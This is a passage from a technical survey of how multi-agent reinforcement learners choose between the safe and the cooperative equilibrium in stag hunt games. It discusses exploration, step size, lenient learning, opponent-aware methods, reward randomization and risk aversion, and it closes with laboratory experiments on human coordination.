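Many programs start with a high exploration rate and lower it over time, which can undo a favourable start. Suppose two Q-learners in the running example both begin by preferring Stag, with ε = 0.8. Each plays Stag 60% of the time, so Stag earns 0.8 on average and Hare earns 1. Once their estimates reflect this, both agents come to prefer Hare. Each then plays Stag only 40% of the time, which lowers Stag's average reward to 0.2. Reducing ε afterwards makes each agent's partner play Hare even more often, so neither agent switches back.

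The limit on the exploration rate ε is much lower in larger groups where everyone has to hunt. With the running example's payoffs, Stag is a best reply for a player in a group of five only if ε is below about 0.19, and in a group of ten only if ε is below about 0.09. An exploration rate of 10% would therefore end cooperation in the group of ten, although it is harmless for a pair.

Agents can explore more without abandoning Stag when training mixes in the partner's reward. With equal weights on the two rewards, the threshold for a pair in the running example falls to 1/3, and Stag survives any exploration rate. Without mixing, random exploration does little to move a pair that has settled on Hare to Stag. At ε = 0.05, both agents try Stag in the same round only once in 1,600 rounds, while each tries it alone about once in 40.

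### Softmax exploration and slow cooling

Softmax exploration uses the logit formula from the population models, with estimated values in place of expected payoffs. Lowering the noise level η during training is called cooling.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse a continuous version of this rule. Up to a constant that sets the speed of learning, the probability x of an action grows at the proportional rate

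(payoff of the action − average payoff) − η·(ln x − average of ln x).

The first bracket is the replicator rule, and the second term raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. Learning comes to rest at a quantal response equilibrium, where each agent's probabilities satisfy the logit formula given the other's behaviour. If both learners in the running example have the same η, both play Stag with the same probability p at every resting point, and

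ln(p / (1 − p)) = (3p − 2)/η.

Solving this equation gives the stable resting points below.

| Noise level η | p at the Stag side | p at the Hare side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| 0.33 | none | 0.002 |
| 1 | none | 0.20 |
| 5 | none | 0.47 |

If the noise level η rises slowly, a pair of agents on the Stag side at first plays Stag a little less often. At η ≈ 0.32 they still play it 88% of the time, but any further increase removes the resting point on that side, and their probability of playing Stag falls to about 0.2%. Lowering η again does not return them to the Stag side, because the Hare side is stable at every noise level.

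Slow cooling from a high noise level also leads the learners to Hare. At η = 5 the only resting point is at 0.47. As η falls, this point moves continuously down the last column towards zero, and the learners follow it. A resting point on the Stag side reappears once η drops below 0.32, but by then the learners are far from it. If η falls before the learners have had time to change their policies, their starting point still matters.

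Leonardos and Piliouras prove that in a symmetric game where Hare is risk-dominant, no resting point at which both players use the same probabilities lies between one half and p*. This gap exists for every η, so no gradual path connects the Stag side to the Hare side. They describe the sudden change with catastrophe theory, the study of how smooth changes in a setting can make a stable state disappear.

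The simulated stag hunt has h = 3, g = 0, c = 2 and m = 1.5, so p* is 0.6. The learners started near Stag, explored more and more, then gradually stopped exploring, and ended at Hare. One agent exploring heavily is enough to cause this, even if the other never explores. The explorer's probability of playing Stag falls towards one half, which is below p*, so its partner learns to play Hare.

Exploration can also help learners reach the better equilibrium. In another of their games, the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and enough exploration moves learners to it even when they start at the worse equilibrium. In a random game with ten actions per player, a cycle of exploration brought learners from 100 different starting points to the same outcome, which happened to be the best one. Where the agents prefer different equilibria, the result can depend on when each agent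 explores and how much.

Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that both the gain and the loss from exploring can be arbitrarily large. Adding the same bonus to h and c in a stag hunt shows why the loss has no limit. The mismatch losses stay the same, so the learners behave exactly as before and exploration still takes them to Hare. But the joint hunt they miss may now be worth a thousand times as much.

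Good individual performance does not prevent this. The same paper proves that each learner's total regret is bounded by a constant. Regret here is how much more the learner could have earned by playing the best fixed policy against its partner's actual behaviour, where earnings include the value of exploring. Two agents that hunt hares easily meet this bound, because neither could have done better against a partner that hunts hares.

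### Step size

A large step size can make an otherwise predictable outcome random. Suppose two policy-gradient learners in the running example each start with a probability of one half of playing Stag, and each has a single score, ln(p/(1 − p)), that determines this probability. If both choose Stag in the first round, which has a probability of 1/4, each score rises by the step size. A step size above 0.69 then takes both agents' probability of playing Stag past the threshold of 2/3. With tiny steps, the randomness of individual rounds averages out before the policies move far, and the pair reliably goes to Hare.

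Step size can change the outcome even without sampling noise. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, study agents that keep their policies fixed during a long batch of rounds and estimate what each action is worth against the partner's current policy. At the end of the batch, an agent makes a soft update, moving the values that guide its behaviour part of the way towards the new estimates:

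new value = (1 − w)·old value + w·estimate.

The step size w lies between 0 and 1. When w = 1, the agent switches immediately to its estimated best reply, which is called a hard update. Agents also skip some updates at random, which prevents them from swapping actions forever.

We apply the rule to the running example, a one-shot stag hunt, with long batches and almost no exploration. Each agent plays Stag if its value gap, the value of Stag minus the value of Hare, is positive. The gap moves towards h − c = 1 if the partner plays Stag and towards −(m − g) = −2 if the partner plays Hare. Two agents that start with the same action therefore keep it.

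If one learner starts with Stag and the other with Hare, each moves towards the other's action, and the first to switch determines the equilibrium. A learner switches when the gap between its estimated values for the two actions closes. The stag hunter's gap moves towards a target twice as far from zero as the hare hunter's, so the stag hunter usually switches first and both end up hunting hare. With tiny steps, the hare hunter switches first only if its starting gap is less than half the stag hunter's, which happens a quarter of the time if all gap sizes up to some maximum are equally likely.

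With hard updates, either agent is equally likely to switch first, because this depends only on which one happens to skip an update. If the four combinations of starting actions are equally common, 50% of pairs reach Stag with hard updates and 37.5% with tiny steps. If Stag were risk-dominant with p* = 1/3, using tiny steps instead of hard updates would raise the share from 50% to 62.5%.

Martucci and colleagues analyse a repeated prisoner's dilemma instead. In one of their two sets of payoffs, each player earns 0.8 from mutual cooperation and 0.5 from mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 1 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Each agent remembers only whether both players cooperated in the previous round. Grim Trigger cooperates if they did and defects otherwise, while All-Defect always defects. A pair playing Grim Trigger can recover from a defection because both agents eventually explore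 cooperation in the same round.

Both strategies are equilibria when the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to the next round's reward relative to the current one, is within a certain range. With these payoffs and ε = 0.05, the range is everything above about 0.44. In some games the range also has an upper limit below 1, and All-Defect is the only equilibrium outside it.

Within the range, choosing between the two strategies is a coordination problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, no exploration and a first round that follows mutual cooperation, two Grim Triggers each earn a discounted average payoff of 0.8, and two All-Defects each earn 0.5. When Grim Trigger plays against All-Defect, Grim Trigger earns 0.45 and All-Defect earns 0.55. These payoffs form a stag hunt with a threshold of only 1/6.

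Even so, agents that make hard updates reach the cooperative equilibrium from only a quarter of starting points. They can also start with two other strategies, one that always cooperates and one that cooperates only after a defection. All-Defect is the best reply to both and to itself, so an agent learns to defect against three of the four possible partners.

Soft updates leave the equilibria and best replies unchanged, but they can change the size of Grim Trigger's basin to anywhere between 1/16 and 3/4. Martucci and colleagues prove that these bounds hold for every step size below 1. At the lower bound, the basin contains only the one starting pair out of sixteen in which both agents already play Grim Trigger.

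Whether slower updating favours cooperation or defection depends on the size of the value gaps, as in the one-shot game. Suppose one agent starts with Grim Trigger and the other with All-Defect. Each agent's best reply is to adopt the other's strategy, and the agent with the larger target gap tends to switch first. Slower updating favours cooperation if that agent is the defector, and defection if it is the one playing Grim Trigger.

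For the payoffs above, Grim Trigger's basin is in theory between 34% and 69% when steps are tiny, exploration is very rare and the discount factor is close to 1. In the most favourable simulations, small steps raised the basin by almost 150% from its hard-update value of 25%. At other settings, slower updating had the opposite effect, making the mixed starting pair more likely to end at All-Defect.

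The exact shares depend on the starting distribution here too. The formula for the mixed pair is based on equally likely starting gaps, but the algorithm draws the values themselves uniformly, which makes small gaps more common. In the one-shot example, this raises the mismatched pairs' chance of reaching Stag from 25% to about 29%.

These simulations calculate values exactly, so they leave out the noise in estimates from a finite batch. Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn examined that noise in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023), also in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one-period memory. According to a summary by Martucci and colleagues, noise from finite batches roughly doubled the frequency of cooperative outcomes compared with noise-free learning. A larger batch gives more accurate estimates but may lead to less cooperation.

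Cooperation between learners can harm everyone else. If the agents set prices for competing firms, a strategy like Grim Trigger can keep prices high for customers by punishing any firm that undercuts the others. Martucci and colleagues cite simulations by Emilio Calvano and his coauthors in which independent Q-learners reached this kind of collusion. Arnoud den Boer, Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel objected that the learners in those simulations took implausibly long to collude. Whether such collusion is common in real markets remains open, but a regulator who looks only at the market would miss the effect of the learners' step size.

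### Failing to find the stag

Two agents that choose at random hunt stag together in a quarter of rounds in a matrix game, but may almost never do so in a larger environment. The agents can then settle on hare because they have not discovered how to hunt stag, even if each would join a competent partner.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, adapted the grid-world stag hunt used by Peysakhovich and Lerer. In their version, a joint hunt earns each agent 25, a plant yields 2, and an agent that meets the stag alone loses 1. An agent freezes once it has received a reward, and the episode ends when both are frozen. Each agent learned separately from its own rewards using PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy moves in each update.

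The researchers created eight versions of the stag hunt by varying whether the agents start in fixed or random positions, whether the stag does, and whether the stag moves randomly or towards the nearest agent. They trained five pairs of agents in each version. In five versions the pairs learned to hunt much of the time, while in the other three they almost always foraged.

Yasir and colleagues conclude that greater complexity pushes agents towards the safe outcome. However, the stag's movement seems to matter more than complexity itself, since the stag moved randomly in all three versions where agents failed. Agents failed when only the movement was random, but did much better when the stag's starting position was random too. This may be because a stag that starts in the centre is four moves from each agent's fixed corner, while a random start sometimes puts it only two moves from both corners.

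They also describe foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but their rewards give p* = 3/26, or about 12%, which makes hunting risk-dominant by the standard definition. In a matrix game with these payoffs, learners that start out hunting about half the time would reach Stag. The risk of hunting with a partner who hunts half the time therefore cannot explain the failure.

Timing is more likely to be the obstacle. If an agent steps onto the stag and its partner arrives at the same moment with probability d, the agent earns 26d − 1 on average, which is more than it gets from the plant only if d exceeds 3/26. An untrained, wandering partner may well arrive less often than that. The agent's rewards are the same whether its partner is unwilling to hunt or does not know how.

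A central controller that chooses both agents' actions can separate these two explanations. In the game from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, such a controller finds the best outcome at once, so the difficulty comes from relying on a partner that learns separately. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single policy to control both agents and maximize their combined reward. It failed in the same three versions even though it had no partner to distrust, which suggests a failure of discovery. However, the controller's results also varied widely between runs in the easier versions.

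The researchers searched for better training settings and then ran the three difficult versions for 12,000 iterations instead of 1,000, but the agents still foraged. A curriculum did help. For the first 500 iterations, plants gave no reward and the agents lost 0.5 points of reward at every time step, so they had a reason to learn to hunt. When the researchers restored the original rewards for another 500 iterations, the agents kept hunting often enough to earn far more than foragers.

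The curriculum alone could not show whether agents had originally failed to discover how to hunt or failed to trust their partners to hunt, because it both trains agents to hunt and gives each one a partner that hunts. But Yasir and colleagues also measured the rewards of trained hunters and foragers in every pairing. In the hardest version, where all three features were random, two hunters earned about 8.4 each, two foragers earned about 1.9 each, and a hunter paired with a forager earned about 0.4. The Stag threshold for choosing between these trained policies is about 0.19, and it is lower in the other two versions. An agent that already knew how to hunt would therefore gain from hunting even if its partner were a trained hunter only one time in five.

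## Learning rules designed to reach the better equilibrium

An ordinary learner judges Stag by how often its partner currently plays it, and early in training the partner plays almost at random. Researchers have tried four ways to address this. An agent can ignore bad results that its partner's exploration may have caused, train in altered versions of the game, account for how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns, or treat risk differently. All four have drawbacks, and some have passed only easy tests.

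### Ignoring bad outcomes

Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, define lenient learners as agents that ignore low rewards that a teammate's mismatched action may have caused. In a simple version of the rule, the agent tries an action several times and learns only from the highest reward.

Suppose an agent in the running example values Stag at 0.5 and moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each new result. It plays Stag three times while its partner plays Hare, Stag and Hare, so it earns −1, 2 and −1. An ordinary learner that uses the average reward, 0, lowers its estimate to 0.45, while a lenient learner uses the highest reward, 2, and raises its estimate to 0.65.

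If the partner keeps playing Stag half the time, it plays Stag at least once in three tries with probability 7/8. The lenient estimate for Stag therefore approaches 7/8 × 2 − 1/8 = 1.625, while the ordinary estimate approaches 0.5. The estimate for Hare stays at 1 in both cases, so two lenient learners that start from random play will learn to hunt stag, while two ordinary learners would learn to hunt hare.

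Panait and his coauthors extended the replicator equations to lenient learners and mapped the basins of good and bad solutions in two benchmark coordination problems. A companion paper, *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners in Multiagent Systems* (2007), finds that lenience gives agents more accurate estimates of their actions' value and makes them more likely to reach the best solution. The estimates can be more accurate even though the rule overestimates on purpose, because Stag will be worth 2 once the partner has learned to hunt, and the lenient estimate of 1.625 is much closer to that than 0.5 is.

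Hysteretic Q-learning achieves a similar effect with two learning rates. The agent uses the higher rate when a reward exceeds its estimate and the lower one when a reward is below it. If the lower rate is a tenth of the higher one and the partner hunts half the time, the estimate for Stag settles at about 1.73.

Frequency-maximum Q-learning estimates each action's value in the ordinary way, but adds a bonus to that estimate when the agent chooses an action. The bonus is the highest reward the action has earned, times the share of tries that earned it, times a weight w. This method works well in the climbing game from the previous section. Against a random partner, the best action averages −6.3 and the safest 3.7, but their highest rewards are 11 and 6, each earned a third of the time. With the bonus, the best action scores higher than the safest whenever w is above 6.

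In the running example, the bonus doesn't help learners who start from random play. Against a partner who hunts half the time, Stag's bonus is w × 2 × 1/2 and Hare's is w × 1 × 1, so the two are equal. Adding 2 to every payoff doesn't change the players' incentives, but it makes Hare's bonus larger than Stag's.

The table shows how often the partner must play Stag for each rule to assign Stag a higher value than Hare, in the running example and in the version with a harsher penalty.

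| Rule | Threshold, g = −1 | Threshold, g = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Lenient, best of 2 tries | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Lenient, best of 3 tries | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Lenient, best of 10 tries | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Hysteretic, lower rate 1/2 of higher | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Hysteretic, lower rate 1/10 of higher | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Frequency-maximum, w = 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Frequency-maximum, w = 10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

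When c = m, as here, learning from the best of k tries lowers the threshold from p* to 1 − (1 − p*)^(1/k). The hysteretic rule multiplies the threshold's odds, p*/(1 − p*), by the ratio of the lower learning rate to the higher one.

Optimism helps only if the low payoffs are temporary. A lenient agent cannot distinguish low payoffs caused by a partner's exploration from those caused by chance. If an action yields 2 or −1 with equal probability, the agent values it exactly as it values hunting with a partner who hunts half the time. It will always prefer that action to a certain 1, even though the action yields only 0.5 on average.

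Optimism can also hurt an agent whose partner has stopped learning. Suppose the partner prefers Hare and plays Stag only 5% of the time, through exploration. An agent that learns from the best of 30 tries values Stag at about 1.36 and keeps playing it, although Stag earns an average of −0.85 per round. A designer can reduce both problems by making agents less lenient as training goes on, but must guess how long the partner will need to learn.

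### Assuming that the partner will cooperate

In Pareto Actor-Critic, each agent is as optimistic as possible and expects the others to aim for the outcome it likes best. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) designed the method for no-conflict games in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In these games, which include every stag hunt, all agents have the same favourite outcomes, so this expectation is reasonable.

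The method trains a critic that estimates the value of every combination of actions. For each of its own actions, an agent finds the partner's action with the highest estimated value for the agent, and updates its policy as if the partner would choose that action.

Christianos and his coauthors illustrate this with the same payoffs as van Damme's game (h = 4, g = 0, c = 3, m = 2), where p* is 2/3. Against a partner that picks at random, Stag averages 2 and Hare 2.5, so an ordinary policy gradient moves towards Hare. Under the optimistic assumption, Stag is worth 4 and Hare 3, whatever the partner does. The push towards Stag is then h − c, which is positive in every stag hunt, so the threshold is zero.

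An ordinary centralized critic fails in the climbing game because each agent still averages over its partner's current behaviour. Pareto Actor-Critic instead takes the maximum over the partner's actions, so it values the best action at 11 rather than −6.3.

The maximum also makes the agents compare equilibria by payoff, which ordinary own-reward learners never do. When a bonus makes Hare payoff-dominant in the running example, Pareto Actor-Critic values Hare at 3 and Stag at 2, so it chooses Hare.

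The method found the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two no-conflict games and in three larger matrix games. It was also the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of the more complex tasks that Christianos and colleagues propose.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With six actions per agent, an agent with one partner has to compare six possible replies, but an agent with nine partners has to compare about 10 million. An extension that approximates the critic with a graph of interactions between agents scales better, and it had the second-highest returns, after the original. All the agents also have to train together, although each can act alone afterwards.

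The theory behind the method guarantees only that, with small steps and a policy stored as a table, each update raises what the agent would earn with the partner it assumes. Whether the real partner behaves as assumed depends on its using the same rule. In the battle of the sexes, where both players want to match but each prefers a different equilibrium, two agents using the rule would each insist on their own favourite and fail to match. In a pure coordination game, the assumption gives them no reason to choose left over right. The maximum also cannot help agents that have never caught a stag together, because their critic has no experience from which to learn the value of a joint hunt.

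### Training in altered games

A designer can also keep an ordinary learning rule and change the rewards until agents learn to hunt stag. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) randomize the rewards in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. They start with a theorem about how rarely ordinary policy gradient reaches the stag equilibrium.

Write the loss from playing Hare against Stag as a fraction ε of the loss from playing Stag against Hare, so that h − c = ε(m − g) with ε below 1. If both starting probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the theorem says that policy gradient reaches Stag with probability at most

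(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

Since p* = 1/(1 + ε), this bound equals 1 − p*². Two learners that both start below p* always reach Hare, and the bound includes every other start as a possible success. The exact basin from the analysis of two learners, 2(1 − p*)², is much smaller. In the running example, the bound is 56% and the exact share is 22%.

Tang and colleagues also ran PPO on four stag hunts with h = 4, c = 3 and m = 1, using ten random seeds for each. The agents rarely reached Stag, and reached it less often as the penalty grew. The thresholds and basins below follow from the payoffs.

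| g | p* | Theorem's upper bound | Exact basin of Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Restarting from new random policies is one remedy, but the theorem implies that the number of restarts must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. With exact gradients it grows with 1/ε², and at g = −100 a pair would need about 5,200 restarts on average.

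Randomizing the rewards avoids this. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions at random.
2. Train a pair of agents with ordinary policy gradient on each.
3. Play every trained pair in the original game and keep the one that scores best.
4. If necessary, continue training that pair on the original rewards.

A second theorem covers the case where all four payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The probability that at least one of the N pairs learns to play Stag is then at least 1 − 0.6^N, however dangerous the original game is.

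The constant 0.6 appears slightly too favourable. Stag is better whatever the partner does in a quarter of the random games, and Hare is in another quarter. In a further quarter, each player does best by choosing the opposite of the partner's action, so the learners end up mismatched. The rest are coordination games, and half of these runs end at Stag because the draw treats both actions alike. Each draw therefore succeeds with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 and fails with probability 0.625, not 0.6. This hardly matters in practice, since the chance that at least one of ten draws succeeds only falls from 99.4% to 99.1%.

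The method is mainly useful in larger games, where the altered rewards give agents a reason to learn a skill that the original rewards discourage. It is unnecessary in a matrix game, because anyone who can run step 3 could just test both agents on Stag. Tang and colleagues describe each situation by a few features, such as events that earn or lose points, and randomize only the weight on each feature. Yasir and colleagues used a hand-picked version of the same idea, a curriculum in which plants temporarily gave no reward.

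Tang and colleagues tested reward randomization in two grid worlds and in Agar.io, an online game. In all three, ordinary policy gradient failed to find the risky cooperative strategies, even with state-of-the-art exploration. Reward randomization found them, along with a range of other strategies, and its best pairs earned much more than pairs trained with ordinary policy gradient. The researchers treat sharing the partner's reward as a special case of their method, and found that it was not enough in these games.

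This method requires N training runs instead of one, and a simulator whose rewards the designer can change. The designer must also choose which features to randomize, and a poor choice could leave out the reward function under which the agents would have learned to hunt.

The return to the original rewards can fail too. Like any pair playing Stag, the agents keep doing so only while their exploration rate stays below 2(1 − p*). At g = −100 this limit is about 2%, so with a typical exploration rate of 5% they would stop playing Stag, even though they had learned to play it in the altered games.

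### Allowing for the partner's learning

An ordinary gradient holds the partner's policy fixed. But the partner is also learning, and an agent that hunts stag more often gives its partner a reason to do the same. Opponent-aware methods add this influence on the partner's learning to the gradient. The best-known early one is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness).

In the running example, suppose both agents play Stag with probability 0.5 and the partner's step size is 0.2. The agent's ordinary slope is 3 × (0.5 − 2/3) = −0.5, which points towards Hare. If the agent raises its own probability of playing Stag slightly, the partner's probability after its next update is higher by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times that amount. The agent's reward rises at a rate of 1.5 with the partner's probability of playing Stag, so the extra term is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The total slope becomes 0.4, which points towards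 Stag.

Since a player in a generalized stag hunt never loses when its partner hunts more, the extra term never pushes the agent towards Hare. When both agents have the same policy, the term has the same effect as adding 0.6 of the partner's reward to the agent's own, which is a prosociality weight of 0.375. This lowers the threshold for two such agents from 0.67 to 0.42. The agent is still selfish, however, and the term disappears if the partner stops learning.

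Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, test a more elaborate method called Meta-MAPG, which takes several future updates into account and adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient. The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for how that policy affects other agents' updates.

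In one experiment, two agents learned to play a stag hunt from every point of a 21 × 21 grid of starting probabilities. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from 27.0% of the starting points and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. The paper doesn't give the game's payoffs, but a basin of 27% suggests that Hare is risk-dominant, with a threshold p* not far from 2/3, since a softmax policy with a threshold of 2/3 has a basin of about 30%.

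To find out which correction was responsible, they compared four versions over 100 paired seeds, so each version started from the same 100 points. They repeated the comparison in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is much harder to reach.

| Method | Stag hunt | Iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
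| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| Both terms (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term accounts for the whole gain in the stag hunt and nearly all of it in the prisoner's dilemma, where 32% and 37% are too close to tell apart with 100 seeds. In the stag hunt, the 95% confidence intervals for 27% and 42% overlap slightly. The grid is stronger evidence of a difference, because Meta-MAPG usually succeeded from 72 starting points where ordinary policy gradient usually failed, and the reverse never happened. These 72 points lie along the boundary between the basins, as expected if a small push early in training can determine which equilibrium the learners reach.

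Several checks support this explanation. At the first update, the peer-learning correction pointed mostly toward mutual cooperation, with an average cosine of 0.83 (1 would be exactly the same direction). With steps as large as Meta-MAPG's, the ordinary gradient had a success rate of only 27.2%, so larger steps alone do not explain the gain. Strengthening the correction raised the share of starting points that reached cooperation from 29.8% with no correction to 62.8% at the strongest setting, though more than a third still ended at Hare.

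Unlike an ordinary gradient, the peer-learning correction may not vanish at a stable equilibrium, so agents that keep using it can settle slightly away from any equilibrium of the real game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose switching the correction off, or gradually reducing it, once the agents have entered the better equilibrium's basin. They prove that the agents then converge to that equilibrium, provided they entered its basin in time and stay in it.

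In the stag hunt, this precaution made no measurable difference. Over 80 seeds, policy gradient reached cooperation in 31.25% of runs without a correction, 41.25% with a constant correction and 42.5% with a correction that was later removed.

With neural networks, the advantage largely disappeared. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained 25 seeds of each method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. At least half of the seeds scored zero with every method. The peer-learning version had the highest average score, 4.77 against 3.10 for independent PPO, but a single seed that scored 117 accounts for 4.68 of the 4.77. Four PPO pairs learned to cooperate to some extent. When the researchers switched the corrections off at a fixed time, none of the 25 seeds succeeded.

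The methods also performed similarly in three other cooperative tasks, and in a prisoner's dilemma every agent learned to defect. The networks used a rough substitute for the exact correction, so these results do not refute the theory. But they give little reason to expect the method to work in large environments, where an agent would also need to know how its partner learns.

### Tests in which neither equilibrium is risk-dominant

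Two recent studies tested their methods in stag hunts that give learners no reason to avoid Stag. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) used h = 5, g = 0, c = 3 and m = 2. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) used a grid world built around a stag hunt with h = 4, g = 0 and c = m = 2. In each game, both mismatch losses are 2, so p* is one half.

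| Test | h | g | c | m | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Gonzales and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Christianos and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tang and colleagues, PPO runs | 4 | −5 to −100 | 3 | 1 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

When p* = 1/2, two learners that start near one half have almost no incentive to favor either action, so even a small bias in the algorithm can decide the outcome. The same bias might be far too weak to do so when p* = 2/3.

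Shi and his coauthors use an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly altered copies of a policy and moves towards those that score best. They add a controller that scores each copy partly against a fixed reference opponent, replaced only occasionally, to make progress easier to measure while the other population changes. They report that all 30 runs reached Stag in a stag hunt they describe as high-risk.

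However, the same evolution strategy without the controller also reached Stag in all 30 runs, as did a neural policy-gradient baseline. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the controller helps agents find Stag. The controller may have other benefits, since it improved convergence in versions of rock-paper-scissors.

Other methods were much less reliable in this game. On average over the 30 runs, players ended up playing Stag with these probabilities:

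- optimistic gradient descent: 0.60 for both players;
- LOLA: 0.47 for one player and 0.53 for the other;
- fictitious play, in which each player best-replies to the partner's past behaviour: 0.47 for both;
- PSRO, which builds up a collection of best replies: 0.23 for both.

LOLA did no better than fictitious play, which is awkward for opponent-aware learning. It should usually succeed from a start near one half, because the ordinary slope in this game is close to zero there and the extra term points towards Stag. The two players' averages differed, so at least some runs ended in a mismatch. The step size or other implementation details may have cancelled the expected advantage, which Shcherbinin and colleagues found only with a different method.

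### Risk attitude and unfamiliar partners

All these rules aim to get agents that train together to hunt the stag. But learning to hunt well with one partner can hurt an agent when it later meets a partner that behaves differently. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs a trained policy with partners it did not train with.

Gonzales and colleagues studied agents with varying degrees of risk aversion. Their algorithm learns the value of each combination of actions, then calculates an equilibrium for risk-averse agents that choose somewhat randomly. With enough randomness and risk aversion, there is only one such equilibrium for any given payoffs, and it changes smoothly as the payoff estimates change, whereas a tiny error in the estimates can move an ordinary Nash equilibrium abruptly from one extreme to the other.

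In a game with p* = 1/2, Stag yields 4 or 0 with equal probability against a partner who plays Stag half the time. That averages 2, which Hare yields for certain, so even a slightly risk-averse agent would choose Hare. By the formula that Mohammadi and colleagues derived for populations, agents with β = −1 would play Stag only if they thought their partner was at least 88% likely to do so.

The grid world has 9 × 9 squares. Agents collect either a stag or a hare and then interact to receive the payoffs, as often as they can within 75 steps. Hares lie close to the starting points, while the stags are in the corners. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt the stag and earned a team return near 60 per episode. The most risk-averse settled on hares and earned about 20. Risk-neutral agents also learned to hunt the stag, as did agents that used Nash equilibria, though both earned less than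 60. (In these experiments a low value of the parameter τ means more risk aversion, while in the paper's theoretical sections it means less.)

Choosing the worse equilibrium explains only part of the gap in returns. Two stag hunters earn twice as much per interaction as two hare hunters, but the returns differ by a factor of three. If nearly all interactions were matched, the hare-hunting pairs must also have completed about a third fewer interactions than the stag-hunting pairs.

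The researchers then made the partner take one fixed action, such as moving in a set direction, instead of following its policy, with a given probability at each step. The risk-averse hare hunters kept most of their return at every probability, while the stag hunters' returns fell sharply.

This comparison measures the share of its original return that each agent kept, so it favours agents whose original return was low. A pair of stag hunters that loses two thirds of its return still earns 20, the same as an undisturbed pair of hare hunters. In the underlying stag hunt, an agent whose partner fails to hunt with probability x earns on average 4(1 − x) from Stag and 2 from Hare. Hare is therefore the better choice only if strangers fail to hunt more than half the time.

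Gonzales and colleagues ran a similar test in *Overcooked*. Agents with moderate risk aversion kept 60–80% of their performance when the partner was disturbed 30% of the time, while the least risk-averse agents, the risk-neutral ones and those that used Nash equilibria kept less than 40%. Unlike in the stag hunt, moderate risk aversion reduced performance only slightly when agents played with their usual partners, so here it seems to be a real improvement.

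They also paired agents that had been trained separately with different algorithms. The risk-averse agents earned at least as much as their partners in almost every pairing, and at moderate levels of risk aversion they earned two to three times as much as partners trained with Nash equilibria. But both cooks receive the same reward for each delivery, so the difference presumably comes from the smaller rewards for steps such as filling the pot. This difference suggests that the risk-averse cook did more of the work, but not that the team delivered more soup.

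Each stag hunt result also comes from a single training seed. The 200 test episodes reduce the noise in measuring a trained policy, but they cannot show whether another training run would have reached the same equilibrium. With p* at one half, a different seed could plausibly have changed the outcome.

To prepare agents for unfamiliar partners, Tang and colleagues also trained a new agent against all the strategies that reward randomization had found, both cooperative and competitive. The agent learned to recognize how its partner was behaving and to cooperate or compete accordingly. Such an agent can observe its partner before choosing between stags and hares, but it needs enough time to do so.

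## Laboratory experiments with people

People who play a coordination game for money also learn from repetition, and the experimenter knows their payoffs. Their behaviour is a useful check on the theory because it doesn't depend on a programmer's choice of step size or exploration rate. But people think about a game before they play it, and a session lasts tens of rounds rather than thousands, which limits the comparison.

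### Effort in large groups and in pairs

When van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied large groups, they replaced the two actions of the stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. The group is in equilibrium whenever everyone chooses the same number. Peysakhovich and Lerer's policy-gradient agents coordinated poorly in this kind of weakest-link game.

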